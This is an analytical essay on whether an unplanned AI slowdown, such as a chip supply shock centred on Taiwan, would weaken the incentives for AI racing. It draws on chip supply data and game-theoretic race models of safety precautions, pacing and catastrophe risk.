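# Whether an unplanned AI slowdown changes the incentives that drive AI racing

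## What is an unplanned AI slowdown, and what drives companies and states to race?

An unplanned AI slowdown is a slowing of frontier AI development that nobody adopted as a policy of restraint. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the few developers that build them. A war, an earthquake or a collapse in funding could cause such a slowdown. The most direct cause would be a supply shock, in which the supply of AI chips (the processors that train and run AI models), or of something chipmakers need, suddenly falls without any AI developer choosing it.

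Many observers describe AI development as a race. Racing means developing AI as fast as possible because a rival might get there first, and accepting some loss of safety as a result. A supply shock would slow the racers down, but it is much less clear whether it would change their reasons for racing.

A chosen pause differs from an unplanned slowdown, even if the two look alike on a graph of computing power. Companies or governments that choose to pause have to agree on what they will give up and how to check that the others do the same. They also set a condition for ending the pause, such as a date or a safety test, and at least some of them must believe that slowing down is right. In a supply shock, developers have made no commitments, and no inspector is checking whether one of them has found a private source of chips. The slowdown ends when the factories run again, whether or not safety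 research has progressed, and developers may wish throughout that it were over. The "pacing" that many people have called for since September 2026 would be a chosen slowdown, in which developers deliberately stay below maximum speed so that safety work can keep up.

An unplanned slowdown can have a deliberate cause. A government might blockade Taiwan, for example, for reasons other than making AI safer. A chip shortage doesn't always mean a slowdown, because supply can grow fast and still lag behind orders. In June 2026 C.C. Wei, the chairman of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all leading AI chips, said that demand had outstripped what the company could supply, but he was describing a year of "insane" growth (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*).

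### How a supply shock reaches AI developers

AI chips last for several years, so when new ones stop arriving, those already in data centres keep running chatbots and coding agents. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that in January 2026 the chips in place had the computing power of more than 15 million Nvidia H100s, a widely used chip from 2022. An opinion column in the Taipei Times (2026) pointed out that developers can put off training their next models and concentrate on selling the ones they have.

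An unplanned slowdown stops the rapid growth in AI computing power. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling roughly every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. In 2023 it rose roughly sixfold. Epoch AI sees hints of further slowing since 2024, but they are not statistically significant. An older Epoch AI estimate of 3.3-fold growth a year was for total capacity rather than quarterly sales, and it covered the period since 2022, including the 2023 surge.

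If chip sales grow 2.5-fold a year and no chips are retired, the installed base grows at the same rate, and the last two years of shipments make up 84% of it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* similarly notes that recent shipments would dominate the stock even if chips lasted forever. If supply then stopped completely, after one year the world would have 40% of the computing power it would otherwise have had, and after two years 16%, even with every existing machine still running. A partial disruption would have a smaller effect.

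Even if chip factories stopped completely, individual developers might not feel it right away. Delivered chips take time to install, so some new capacity would keep coming online after the stoppage. Epoch AI also finds that the top developers do not use much of the world's AI compute (the computing power that trains and runs AI models). A rich company could therefore keep growing for a while by buying or renting capacity from others, even if the world's total stayed flat.

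The hardware would eventually become too old to train frontier models. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* reports a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. But developers drop old chips because better ones are on sale, so in a shortage they would presumably keep using the old ones longer. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which proposes international AI institutions modeled on nuclear ones, says that companies must keep buying new generations of chips to stay competitive, but this is true only while their rivals can buy them too.

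### Why so much depends on Taiwan

Most of the companies known for AI chips only design them. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD send their designs to TSMC, which makes the chips and has most of its plants in Taiwan. The supply-chain study *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts Taiwan's share of the most advanced logic chips at 92%, citing work published in 2021. It puts TSMC's share of advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory into a working AI chip, at roughly 90%.

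Established chipmakers keep their advantage because of cost and accumulated skill. MacroPolo's *AI Chips Key Takeaways* explains that a new entrant needs enormous capital, equipment of atomic precision and highly trained staff. The supply chain has other bottlenecks too. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make most of the fast memory that AI chips need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits. There is little spare supply to make up for a loss. Epoch AI found that the four largest American designers of AI chips took more than 90% of the world's supply of advanced packaging and fast memory in 2025.

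TSMC is building plants in Arizona, Japan and Germany. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, Sherry Hsiao doubts that the American plants will make a meaningful difference before the contest with China reaches a decisive stage. Estimates of how long the world would need to replace Taiwan's output vary widely. The essay *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites one report's estimate that other firms would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and a prediction from another discussion that world processor output would stay at early-2000s levels for perhaps 15 years.

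Some disruptions would not stop Taiwan's chip production. The war between Iran and the US and Israel, which began at the end of February 2026, mostly closed the Strait of Hormuz, the route for a fifth of the world's liquefied natural gas and about a third of its helium. Taiwan's chip plants need both. Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) nevertheless judged an interruption unlikely, because chipmaking is so profitable. TSMC's electricity bill was under 3% of its revenue in 2024, so power prices would have to rise well over tenfold to threaten the plants, and chipmakers could outbid other buyers for helium. Figures from later in the year show no interruption. The computing power of the Google chips shipped by Broadcom, Google's design partner, doubled between the second and third quarters, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Expensive inputs are therefore probably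 not enough to cause an unplanned slowdown, though losing the plants would be.

### Four incentives to race

The most obvious incentive to race is commercial. The developer with the best model can hope to win the most valuable customers, and can hope for even more if recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI, makes a small lead grow by itself. Companies spend heavily for this reason. Epoch AI estimates in *Our latest work* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. The incentive would weaken if the second-best developer could earn almost as much as the best. One sign of this is Hsiao's report that Chinese models that anyone can download now offer companies a cheaper, competitive alternative, though the leading developers have kept increasing their spending.

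Developers also have to satisfy investors, who put in money now based on what later models might earn. Private investment in AI in the United States came to $285.9 billion in 2025, according to a Stanford study reported by Fortune (2026). The need for capital can override scruples. Epoch AI recounts a leaked memo in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why he would seek money from the Gulf states despite his reservations about enriching "dictators". A company that slows down alone risks losing its funding to a faster one. The pressure would ease only if investors stopped treating speed as a sign of a good investment, which they might do if they came to doubt the returns. They would also have little reason to punish a company for a delay that hit all its competitors equally.

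Rivalry between governments works similarly. AI is a strategic priority in China, and Lawfare describes its developers as only a few months behind the American ones, though it is debatable whether Xi Jinping and other leaders think that human-level AI is near. Governments often want a certain position relative to their rivals rather than a given level of technology. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) is unusually frank about this. It wants a shift in data centre construction that keeps the "center of gravity in the democratic world", without faster construction overall. A government with that aim could accept slower progress if its rival slowed at least as much. The rivalry itself would weaken only if each side believed either that coming second was tolerable or that the other side would also hold back and could not cheat undetected.

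The last incentive is the fear that a less careful rival will win, which can push even a developer that would prefer to go slowly to race. Such a developer reasons that if somebody is going to build very powerful AI, it should be someone who takes the dangers seriously, so it must stay ahead. The argument is hard for any competitor to reject, because each can believe that it is the careful one. The argument would be weaker if developers had good evidence that their rivals were equally careful, or if rules bound all of them to the same precautions. The same fear can also lead towards such rules. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* predicts that states with their own safety regimes will object when others train frontier models without safeguards, because an unsafe system built abroad could harm them too.

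### Resumption or reset

On the resumption view, an unplanned slowdown leaves these incentives unchanged, and the same race resumes later. The argument for this view is strong because a shortage limits what developers can do but doesn't change what they would gain by doing it. Nobody has won the prize, the rival is still there, and every developer expects the others to buy chips as soon as they are back on sale. Holding back is no safer than before, and a developer that became more cautious during the slowdown would start later than the others.

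The reset view holds that a forced break can change norms, institutions or leadership enough to change the race. Its best argument starts from the observation that the incentives are largely expectations, and that expectations need fresh evidence. Investors pay for the next model because the last one was better than the one before, and governments fear falling behind because the front keeps moving. A couple of years without visible progress would take that evidence away. A break would also remove the hardest step in any agreement to slow down, which is that whoever stops first loses ground. In a shortage everybody has already stopped, and a promise not to build what one cannot build anyway costs very little. (The cheapness of the promise is also its weakness, since keeping it proves nothing about what anyone will do when chips return.)

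An unplanned slowdown could substantially worsen the incentives that drive racing. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* considers a war that starts for reasons unrelated to AI and slows AI development by cutting off the supply of chips. If leaders recognise AI's importance during the war, the author expects attacks on data centres, secret state projects and little room for safety research or coordination. The author calls these thoughts mostly speculation, and adds that mutual sabotage could delay advanced AI significantly.

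Much depends on the shock itself: how evenly it falls, how long it lasts, and whether anyone can foresee its end.

The resumption view best fits a delay that sets every competitor back by the same amount of time and leaves their relative positions unchanged. Real shocks usually affect competitors unequally. The closure of Hormuz raised gas prices by about 70% in Europe and Asia but left them stable in the United States. A halt at TSMC would directly affect American chip designers, while Huawei, which export controls have restricted from using TSMC, has its chips made through a separate supply chain. The halt would also affect countries with very different reserves of AI compute, since 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has gone to the US and about 10% to China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

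The backlog of chips awaiting installation could absorb a gap of a few months. In a gap of twenty months, the industry would miss about two doublings in the rate at which it adds computing power. A gap of fifteen years would outlast several governments and probably some of the companies. It is easy to believe that the same race would resume after a few months, but hard to believe it would after fifteen years, when many of the racers would be new.

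Knowing when a slowdown will end matters because AI developers commit themselves early. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so a company that knows chips will return in two years should start building now. For that company, the race has hardly stopped. Without a date, the company and its investors have to guess whether it should keep paying for land, power and staff. The Hormuz crisis had no clear end date. A day after the ceasefire of April 8, 2026, few ships were moving, and nobody could say whether the truce would hold. Expectations can change more when the end is uncertain. Bargaining is also harder, because no party can tell how much it would be giving up.

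## What do formal models predict when every competitor is delayed equally?

No real shortage would delay every competitor equally, but assuming an equal delay separates the effect of lost time from a shortage's other possible effects. If lost time alone weakens a race, the reset view needs little further support; otherwise, it must depend on some other change during the break.

Economists have modeled races for new technology since the 1970s, and a few have modeled AI races directly. They usually look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no competitor can gain by changing only its own. Delaying every competitor equally matters in such a model if it changes the equilibrium or moves the competitors from one equilibrium to another.

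### An AI race without a calendar

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

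A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

A team that slightly reduces its safety level s becomes more likely to win, and winning is worth s × e to it, where e is enmity. It also becomes more likely to cause a disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway. These two effects balance in equilibrium. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each of n teams chooses s = μ/(en), or full safety if μ is at least en. More enmity or more teams therefore raises the risk. A larger μ lowers it, because reducing safety then helps a team less relative to skill.

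Two teams with maximum enmity and μ = 2 choose full safety, and the formula gives no risk of disaster. With five teams, the risk is 60%.

The risk is higher when teams know more about each other's capabilities. The same two teams run a 33% risk if each knows only its own capability and a 42% risk if each also knows the other's. When all capabilities are public, the leader takes only the precautions its lead allows, so two closely matched teams take hardly any. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take fewer precautions. Adding teams can then reduce the risk, since a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. At e = 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to 1.3%.

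*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) attributes the finding that public knowledge of teams' capabilities can increase risk partly to the assumption that the slightest lead decides the race. If luck also plays a large part, public knowledge is often safer than private knowledge, because teams compete less when they know they are far apart.

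Calendar time does not appear in either model. Each team chooses its level of safety once, and the choice depends on μ, e, n and what the teams know. If every team starts a year late and none of those has changed, they take the same precautions and run the same risk as they would have without the delay. This supports the resumption view only weakly, because a model without time cannot show any effect of a delay. Armstrong and colleagues mention that in a long race teams would gradually lower their precautions until they reached the equilibrium. A delay might interrupt that decline, but the teams would have the same reasons to continue it afterwards.

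### A patent race with a delay in it

The classic patent race model includes time. In Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), identical firms invest in research, and the first to make a discovery wins a prize. More investment brings the discovery sooner on average, but the date is random. Lee and Wilde's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1980) keeps this set-up but has firms pay for research continuously until one succeeds, in addition to a fixed cost of entry, which is closer to how an AI developer spends money.

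Suppose a firm spends x a year. It makes the discovery at a rate h, which depends on x, and its rivals together make it at a rate a. The prize is worth V. The race is still running after t years with probability exp(−(a + h)t), and while it runs the firm expects to earn hV and pay x per year. Adding this up over all future years, with a discount rate of r, gives the value of being in the race:

(hV − x) / (a + h + r)

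Suppose all research stops for D years, starting today, and firms make no discoveries and spend nothing on research during that time. When the stoppage ends, the firms face the same race as before, and it is worth as much to them then as it would have been today. Discounted to today at rate r, that value is multiplied by exp(−rD).

In a model where an equal delay only postpones payoffs, it multiplies all of a firm's payoffs by the same discount factor, however much the firm spends. The spending plan that was best before the delay is therefore still best after it. This is true of every firm, so the old equilibrium is still an equilibrium. For example, with a continuously compounded discount rate of 10% and a one-year delay, the factor is 0.905. A firm for which racing hard was worth 50 and going slowly 40 now compares 45.2 with 36.2, and still races. The result holds even if firms have different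 discount rates, because each firm compares only its own payoffs, which all shrink in the same proportion.

The timing of payment matters more in Loury's version, where a firm pays for all its research at the start. If the firm pays after the delay, nothing changes. If it has to pay during the delay, the wait reduces the present value of the prize but not of the cost. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a two-year delay would take 18% off the prize, and a firm would invest less for any given effort by its rivals. AI developers that have to order data centres before chips are available again are partly in this position, but the effect applies only to commitments made during the shortage.

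The neutral result needs several assumptions:

- The delay stops every firm for the same length of time.
- Firms come out of it knowing what they knew before, without having learned or forgotten anything that affects their chances.
- The prize is worth the same whenever somebody wins it, counted in the money of that date, and the race has no deadline.
- Any bills that continue during the delay are too small to drive a firm out.
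- Firms discount the future as before and expect the same behaviour from their rivals.

Bills for idle staff and buildings don't change a firm's best plan for the restarted race, because they are the same whatever the firm does later. They can make the firm leave the race, though, if they exceed the discounted value of staying.

The effect of an equal delay is harder to predict when firms accumulate knowledge. In both of these models, a firm's past research has no effect on its present chance of success. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, object that this is hardly a race, since no firm can pull ahead. They study firms whose chances improve with experience. If the market can't support two firms researching to the end, and the follower cannot overtake the leader, even the smallest head start can make the follower drop out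 at once.

A uniform delay is still neutral when experience counts, provided that competitors keep the experience they have, because the leader resumes with the same lead over the same rival. But in a model where a tiny lead is decisive, even a slightly uneven delay could settle the race, for example if chips reached one of two evenly matched firms a few weeks before the other.

Firms may also lose knowledge during a delay. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, lets each firm's stock of knowledge decay, as it does when experienced staff leave. At a decay rate of 20% a year, a firm that did no research for two years would keep about two thirds of its stock. Doraszelski finds that firms tend to spend less on research as their knowledge grows. This suggests firms that had lost much of their knowledge would spend more when they resumed research than when they stopped.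 AI developers would probably lose less than this, because their existing chips would keep running and much of their research would continue.

A deadline can also make an equal delay non-neutral. *A Dynamic Game of R and D* (Reinganum, 1982) gives the race a fixed end date, after which firms abandon it. In equilibrium, their research effort depends only on the current date and rises as the deadline approaches. Firms returning from a year's delay would resume at the faster pace planned for that later date, with a year less in which to succeed. Part of the rise comes from the odd assumption that firms discount their costs but not the prize. *Patent Races and Market Structure* (Vickers, 1985) shows that if firms discount both and the end date is far away, the equilibrium is a special case of Lee and Wilde's, so the delay is neutral again.

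### A safety threshold that keeps rising

The most serious objection to this argument is that nothing useful happens in a patent race while firms wait, whereas safety research might catch up during an AI slowdown. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which was prompted by the calls for pacing in September 2026, includes that possibility directly.

In one model, two firms each choose a speed of development at every moment, from zero (pausing) to one (racing). A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds, so a month of racing adds one unit if time is measured in months. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and of institutions, rises at a constant speed g between zero and one. A firm is pacing when it stays at the threshold by developing at speed g. Because g is less than one, the capability of a firm that keeps racing eventually exceeds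 the threshold.

Both firms face a risk of disaster when the more capable one is above the threshold, and no risk otherwise. The hazard, which is the rate at which a disaster occurs given that it has not happened yet, stays the same or grows as that firm's distance above the threshold grows. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. If the more capable firm is above the threshold when both firms pause, the hazard continues until safety catches up.

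A firm's profit rises at rate α as its own capability grows and falls at a smaller rate β as its rival's capability grows. Each firm's profit therefore grows at α − β if both race and at g(α − β) if both pace. Pacing together lowers each firm's profit growth by (1 − g)(α − β) but avoids the hazard.

A firm that slows down alone loses more, (1 − g)α, because its rival's progress keeps reducing its profit as before. It also gains safety only while it is ahead, because if it is level or behind, its rival moves the frontier above the threshold anyway.

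In the paper's main result, Fudenberg and Koh use these two costs as cutoffs for the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold as valuable as it is under the actual risk. The right-hand column gives the cutoffs for α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5.

| Effective hazard | Which behaviour can be an equilibrium | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing | Below 0.5 |
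| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | Both racing and pacing | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1 − g)α | Only pacing | Above 1 |

The table covers strategies that depend only on the firms' current capabilities and the current threshold. When the hazard is low, a firm gains more from racing than it loses from the risk, even if its rival would have paced. When the hazard is high, a firm that is slightly ahead prefers to slow down for a while even if its rival never does, which rules out perpetual racing. Between the cutoffs, each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

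The cutoffs depend on the speed of safety progress and the profit rates, and the effective hazard depends on the risk profile, the discount rate and g. Neither the cutoffs nor the hazard depends on the frontier's current distance from the threshold. A freeze that changes this distance but none of the parameters therefore leaves the firms in the same row of the table.

### A twelve-month freeze, worked through

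The following example applies Fudenberg and Koh's model to a supply shock, which their paper doesn't consider. In it, g = 0.5, and both firms start level with each other and exactly on the safety threshold. A shock then holds both at speed zero for 12 months while safety progress continues at its usual rate.

| Month | Capability, no freeze | Capability, 12-month freeze | Safety threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
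| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 12 | 0 | 6 |
| 24 | 24 | 12 | 12 |
| 36 | 36 | 24 | 18 |

At the end of the freeze, safety is 6 units ahead. If the firms race, this lead shrinks by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 units a month, so they have 6/0.5 = 12 months of development without risk. In month 24 they are back on the threshold. Their profits are higher because they are more capable, but they face the same choice between racing and pacing as in month 0. If racing was the only equilibrium in month 0, it still is in month 24.

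By month 36, the capabilities of firms that keep racing are 6 units ahead of safety, a gap they would have reached in month 12 without the freeze. The freeze has therefore postponed the danger by 24 months, twice its own length. A freeze of length D postpones it by D/(1 − g), where g is the pace of safety research as a fraction of the pace of capabilities, so the delay is longer when safety research moves faster. Two years is a real benefit to people who would otherwise have been living with the risk. But the hazard never falls to zero for firms that race forever, so a disaster still becomes certain in the long run.

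The example also depends on the threshold rising at full speed during the freeze. If safety research also stopped because it needed the missing chips, the firms would be at the threshold when the freeze ended, and the freeze would be as neutral as in the patent race.

Even with every parameter fixed, a uniform freeze can change what firms do in this model in one way, by bringing them closer to the safety threshold. Under the pacing strategy, two level firms pause until safety catches up if they are a little above the threshold, but race if they are so far above it that they would lose too much by waiting. Suppose the dividing line is 4 units above the threshold and the firms are 7 units above it. Without a freeze, they race and the distance grows. A 12-month freeze reduces the distance to 1 unit, after which both firms prefer to pause for two more months and then pace.

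This supports the reset view, but only under three conditions. The hazard must be high enough for pacing to be an equilibrium, the firms must already be following a strategy under which they would pace if safety were closer, and they must survive the freeze, during which the hazard continues. If they were following the racing strategy, the smaller distance to safety would make no difference.

### When development becomes slower for good

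A shortage might lower the firms' top speed for years instead of stopping them for months. In the model, this cuts the maximum speed from 1 to m. If time is measured in units of 1/m months, the top speed is 1 again. In each unit, safety rises by g/m, firms discount the future by r/m, and the hazard builds up by 1/m times its old amount. The effect of capability on profit stays the same. The slower race is therefore identical to the original one with g, r and the hazard all divided by m.

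Fudenberg and Koh show that faster safety progress and a higher hazard both favour pacing. A higher discount rate favours racing, because the worst risks of a race come late and impatient firms give them less weight. Because these changes have opposing effects, their directions alone do not determine the net effect.

If the hazard is the same at every distance above the threshold, the discount rate doesn't affect the cutoffs, and the slowdown favours pacing. The hazard at which pacing becomes possible falls from (1 − g)(α − β) to (m − g)(α − β), measured in the old units. With g = 0.5, α − β = 1 and a top speed m of 0.6, it falls from 0.5 to 0.1. If m is no higher than g, firms on the threshold can run at full speed without getting ahead of safety, so the conflict disappears.

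In one of the paper's examples where the hazard rises with distance, α = 2, β = 1, r = 3, g = 0.5 and the effective hazard is 0.9, so racing and pacing are both possible. Cutting the top speed to 0.6 gives an effective hazard of about 0.38 in the new units. This is above both cutoffs, which are about 0.17 and 0.33, so racing is no longer an equilibrium.

A lasting slowdown therefore looks considerably more promising than a freeze, but only if safety research keeps its speed while everything else slows. If safety research slows in proportion, g/m is no higher than g was before. The only remaining effects are the higher hazard and the higher discount rate, and their balance depends on how the risk grows with distance. The slowdown also has to last, because the old top speed and the old cutoffs return when the chips do.

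*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a simpler model, in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Giving every firm more resources always brings advanced AI sooner. Whether it raises or lowers the risk of disaster when that AI arrives depends on whether the market is above or below a certain size. Taking resources away from every firm would therefore delay advanced AI, but could make the eventual outcome either safer or more dangerous.

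### Moving from one equilibrium to another

A break could matter most in the range where racing and pacing are both equilibria. In the paper's example with an effective hazard of 0.9, level firms on the threshold get 0.40 per unit of current profit if they pace together and about 0.345 if they race together, so both would prefer to pace. But a firm that slows down against a rival determined to race does worse than if it had raced too. When a leader on the threshold waits for such a rival to catch up and then resumes racing, it gets 0.3396 instead of 0.3448.

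Two leaders of AI companies have described their position in similar terms. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too, and he answered "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote both men in *Racing to Ruin*, a companion paper from July. If they meant it, the problem lies partly in what each company expects the others to do, and those expectations can change without any change in profits or risks.

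A forced break might change what the firms expect of each other. After 12 months without progress, both have seen the market survive a standstill and know that safety has advanced. They also have a natural date to start pacing, the day they reach the threshold again. If each firm came to expect the other to pace from that day, pacing would be in its own interest and nobody would need to enforce it.

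The model does not imply that this will happen. Racing is still an equilibrium after the freeze, and two firms that expected each other to race have no reason in the model to change that expectation. The model does not specify how firms settle on one equilibrium when there are two.

Firms may still race after the freeze even if they can act on the whole history of the race, including the freeze itself. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can sustain pacing under some conditions by threatening to race forever if either one stops pacing. They could adopt this arrangement when the freeze ends, but they could also have adopted it earlier. When the hazard is below the lower cutoff and firms discount the future heavily enough, firms that are level at the threshold race forever in every equilibrium, whatever they remember.

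Secrecy makes the move to pacing harder. In an extension of the model, a firm's new capabilities stay hidden for a fixed lag before it deploys them, so a firm that breaks a pacing arrangement can build a lead before its rival responds. With g = 0.5 and a lag of six months, the lead would be 3 units. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing is possible only if the lag is short enough, while joint racing is an equilibrium at any lag. A freeze does not shorten the lag, so the temptation to sprint in secret returns once chips are available again.

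*Racing to Ruin* includes trust as an explicit quantity. The model has no safety progress, so the hazard depends only on how advanced the technology is. A firm that stops can't start again, and each firm thinks its rival might be a type that never stops. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate trust, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria. If trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. A delay that raised trust could therefore move the firms out of the range where every equilibrium ends in disaster.

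A forced stop is poor evidence of whether a rival would pause by choice. A firm that would gladly pause and a firm that would never pause both stop when they cannot get more chips. Since both behave the same way, a rational observer should trust its rival as much after the freeze as before it. To learn more, the observer would have to watch something the rival was still free to choose, such as how it used the chips it already had.

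## What would a delay have to change for racing to weaken?

Lost time alone does little to weaken a race in these models, so the reset view holds only if a supply shock also changes something else. In other models of AI races, that could be how distant the prize is, how much it is worth, what happens to whoever comes second, or how bad a catastrophe would be. A chip shortage would change some of these only slightly, and others in ways that strengthen the race.

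### The distance to the prize

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models an AI race as W development steps. Two developers share a small income b at each step, and the first to finish all the steps wins a large prize B. A developer that skips precautions saves their cost and moves s times as fast. But with probability p, it suffers a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. It may also be caught at any step and lose that step's income.

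The model has a population of 100 developers that tend to copy whoever is doing better, so it doesn't assume perfectly rational players. Some always take precautions and some never do. Others reciprocate, starting out safe and then copying their rival's last move.

When W is small, the prize matters far more than the income along the way. Two unsafe developers get their half of the prize s times as fast as two safe ones, but keep it only with probability 1 − p, so both would be better off being safe if p is above 1 − 1/s. But an unsafe developer always beats a safe one to the prize, so safe behaviour spreads only if p is above 1 − 1/(3s). If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. When p is between them, unsafe development takes over although everyone would do better being safe. Reciprocity doesn't help, because a developer that copies its rival's unsafe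 behaviour after the first step is already behind and never catches up.

When W is large, the income from each step outweighs the distant prize, and the safe strategies usually do better. *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the paper, concludes that reciprocity is then enough to sustain safety even if shortcuts are hard to detect, much as the threat of racing can sustain pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The payoffs somewhat favor reciprocity, because a developer that copies an unsafe rival runs no risk of a setback itself. With a 10% chance of being caught at each step, reciprocity beats shortcuts in a very long race if p is above about 0.25. If copying shortcuts carried the usual risk, p would have to be above about 0.5.

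A supply shock doesn't add steps to the race, so a prize that was 100 steps away is still 100 steps away when the chip supply recovers. Slower steps make a small difference, because a developer earns more from its existing products during each step. In the paper's main example, the prize is 10,000 and the income per step is 4. In a race of 100 steps, the prize is worth 100 per step, or 25 times the income. If each step took twice as long and monthly income stayed the same, the prize per step would still be 12.5 times the income. Development would have to become 25 times slower for the income per step to equal the prize per step.

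A long slowdown delays a distant prize more than a near one. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates how compute growth affects the length of tasks that AI can complete. In its model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of task length. In an illustrative scenario, AI that succeeds at month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. The model rules out rapid self-improvement through software alone, which would need few new chips. If the model is right, a lasting halving of compute growth would turn a five-year wait into ten years, but a six-month wait into only one year. Developers that believe they are close to the prize would therefore have little reason to race less.

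Developers' beliefs about how close general AI is may matter more than how close it actually is. Han and colleagues warn in the earlier version that advertising general AI as imminent could speed up the race and reduce precautions. A shortage with no visible end could slow the race and increase precautions, but one with a known end probably would not.

Experimental evidence for this type of model is mixed. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Domingos and Han in which people played a similar two-player race. The theory predicted that players would open with shortcuts when the maximum setback risk was 60% and with precautions when it was 90%, but their opening moves showed no clear difference between the two risk levels. Exploratory analyses instead linked players' later shortcuts to their rival's last move, whether they were ahead or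 behind, and their own first move. The experiment compared risk levels rather than distances to the prize, so it doesn't test the horizon result directly.

### The size of the prize

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much of a race comes from competition for a prize. In its model, three developers go through a "takeoff period", which starts with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its compute to use to make its AI more capable. A catastrophe at any of them destroys the value of all three. If there is no catastrophe, one wins a commercial prize, and each keeps some value whether or not it wins.

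In the main scenario, the developers spend half of their compute on this research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% risk of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would cut that share to 0.06%. They would then finish in 69 months, with a 6% risk.

The difference arises because a racing developer demands more safety in return for a month's delay. Gan measures this safety as a reduction in the total hazard over the period. At full speed, the total is 1.39. Under the common rule, a month's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the total by 0.0025, enough to make up for receiving profits later. A racing developer demands a reduction of about 0.083. Of this, 0.0025 again makes up for later profits, 0.005 arises because the developer counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, and the remaining 0.075 makes up for its lower chance of winning the contest.

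Gan then removes the contest and the undercounting of shared hazard one at a time. The result depends on which is removed first, because each makes the other worse. A developer that ignores two thirds of the hazard responds much more strongly to any reward for speed. The table shows the contest's share of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule.

| | 75% risk at full speed | 25% risk at full speed |
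|---|---|---|
| Risk under the common rule | 6% | 4% |
| Contest's share, if removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest's share, if removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two | 65% | 44% |

The contest is therefore the larger cause of racing in the high-risk case, while the shared hazard is the larger cause on average in the low-risk case. A delay of equal length for every developer changes neither, because the odds of winning depend only on the differences between arrival dates, and each developer still takes only a third of the hazard into account. For a similar reason, Gan expects the race to stay just as fast under the White House Accord of September 2026, which covers safety controls but not speed.

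A weaker contest would help considerably. If a head start mattered half as much, the takeoff period would last 29 months and the risk would be 49%. The effect would be about the same if the prize made up a quarter of what the developers stand to gain instead of half. A shortage could achieve that without shrinking the prize only by tripling the value that each developer keeps whether or not it wins. It might raise the earnings of companies that already have chips, but a threefold rise that outlasts the shortage seems unlikely.

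These figures illustrate a scenario and are not measurements. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also chose the strength of the contest so that the model would produce a race with half of compute going to research, so the contest's large role is partly a result of that choice. If the risk at full speed is below about 12%, the model can produce such a race without a contest. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the risk are between 5% and 10%, though these estimates don't assume a full-speed takeoff.

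The calibration also assumes that compute doubles every six months whatever the developers do. A supply shock would end that growth. Gan doesn't study that case, but his equations can be solved for it. Suppose compute stops growing at the start of the takeoff period, while safety research continues and everything else stays the same. If the developers still spent half their compute on capability research, they would take about 32 months instead of 18, and the risk would fall from 75% to about 63%.

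However, the developers would not keep their research share at half. Safety research would have had more time, so less hazard would remain for another month of delay to remove. That month would reduce total hazard by only about 0.045, well short of the 0.083 that a racing developer demands. Each developer would therefore raise its research share to the model's limit of 95%. They would finish in about 23 months, with a risk of about 77%, slightly higher than without the shock.

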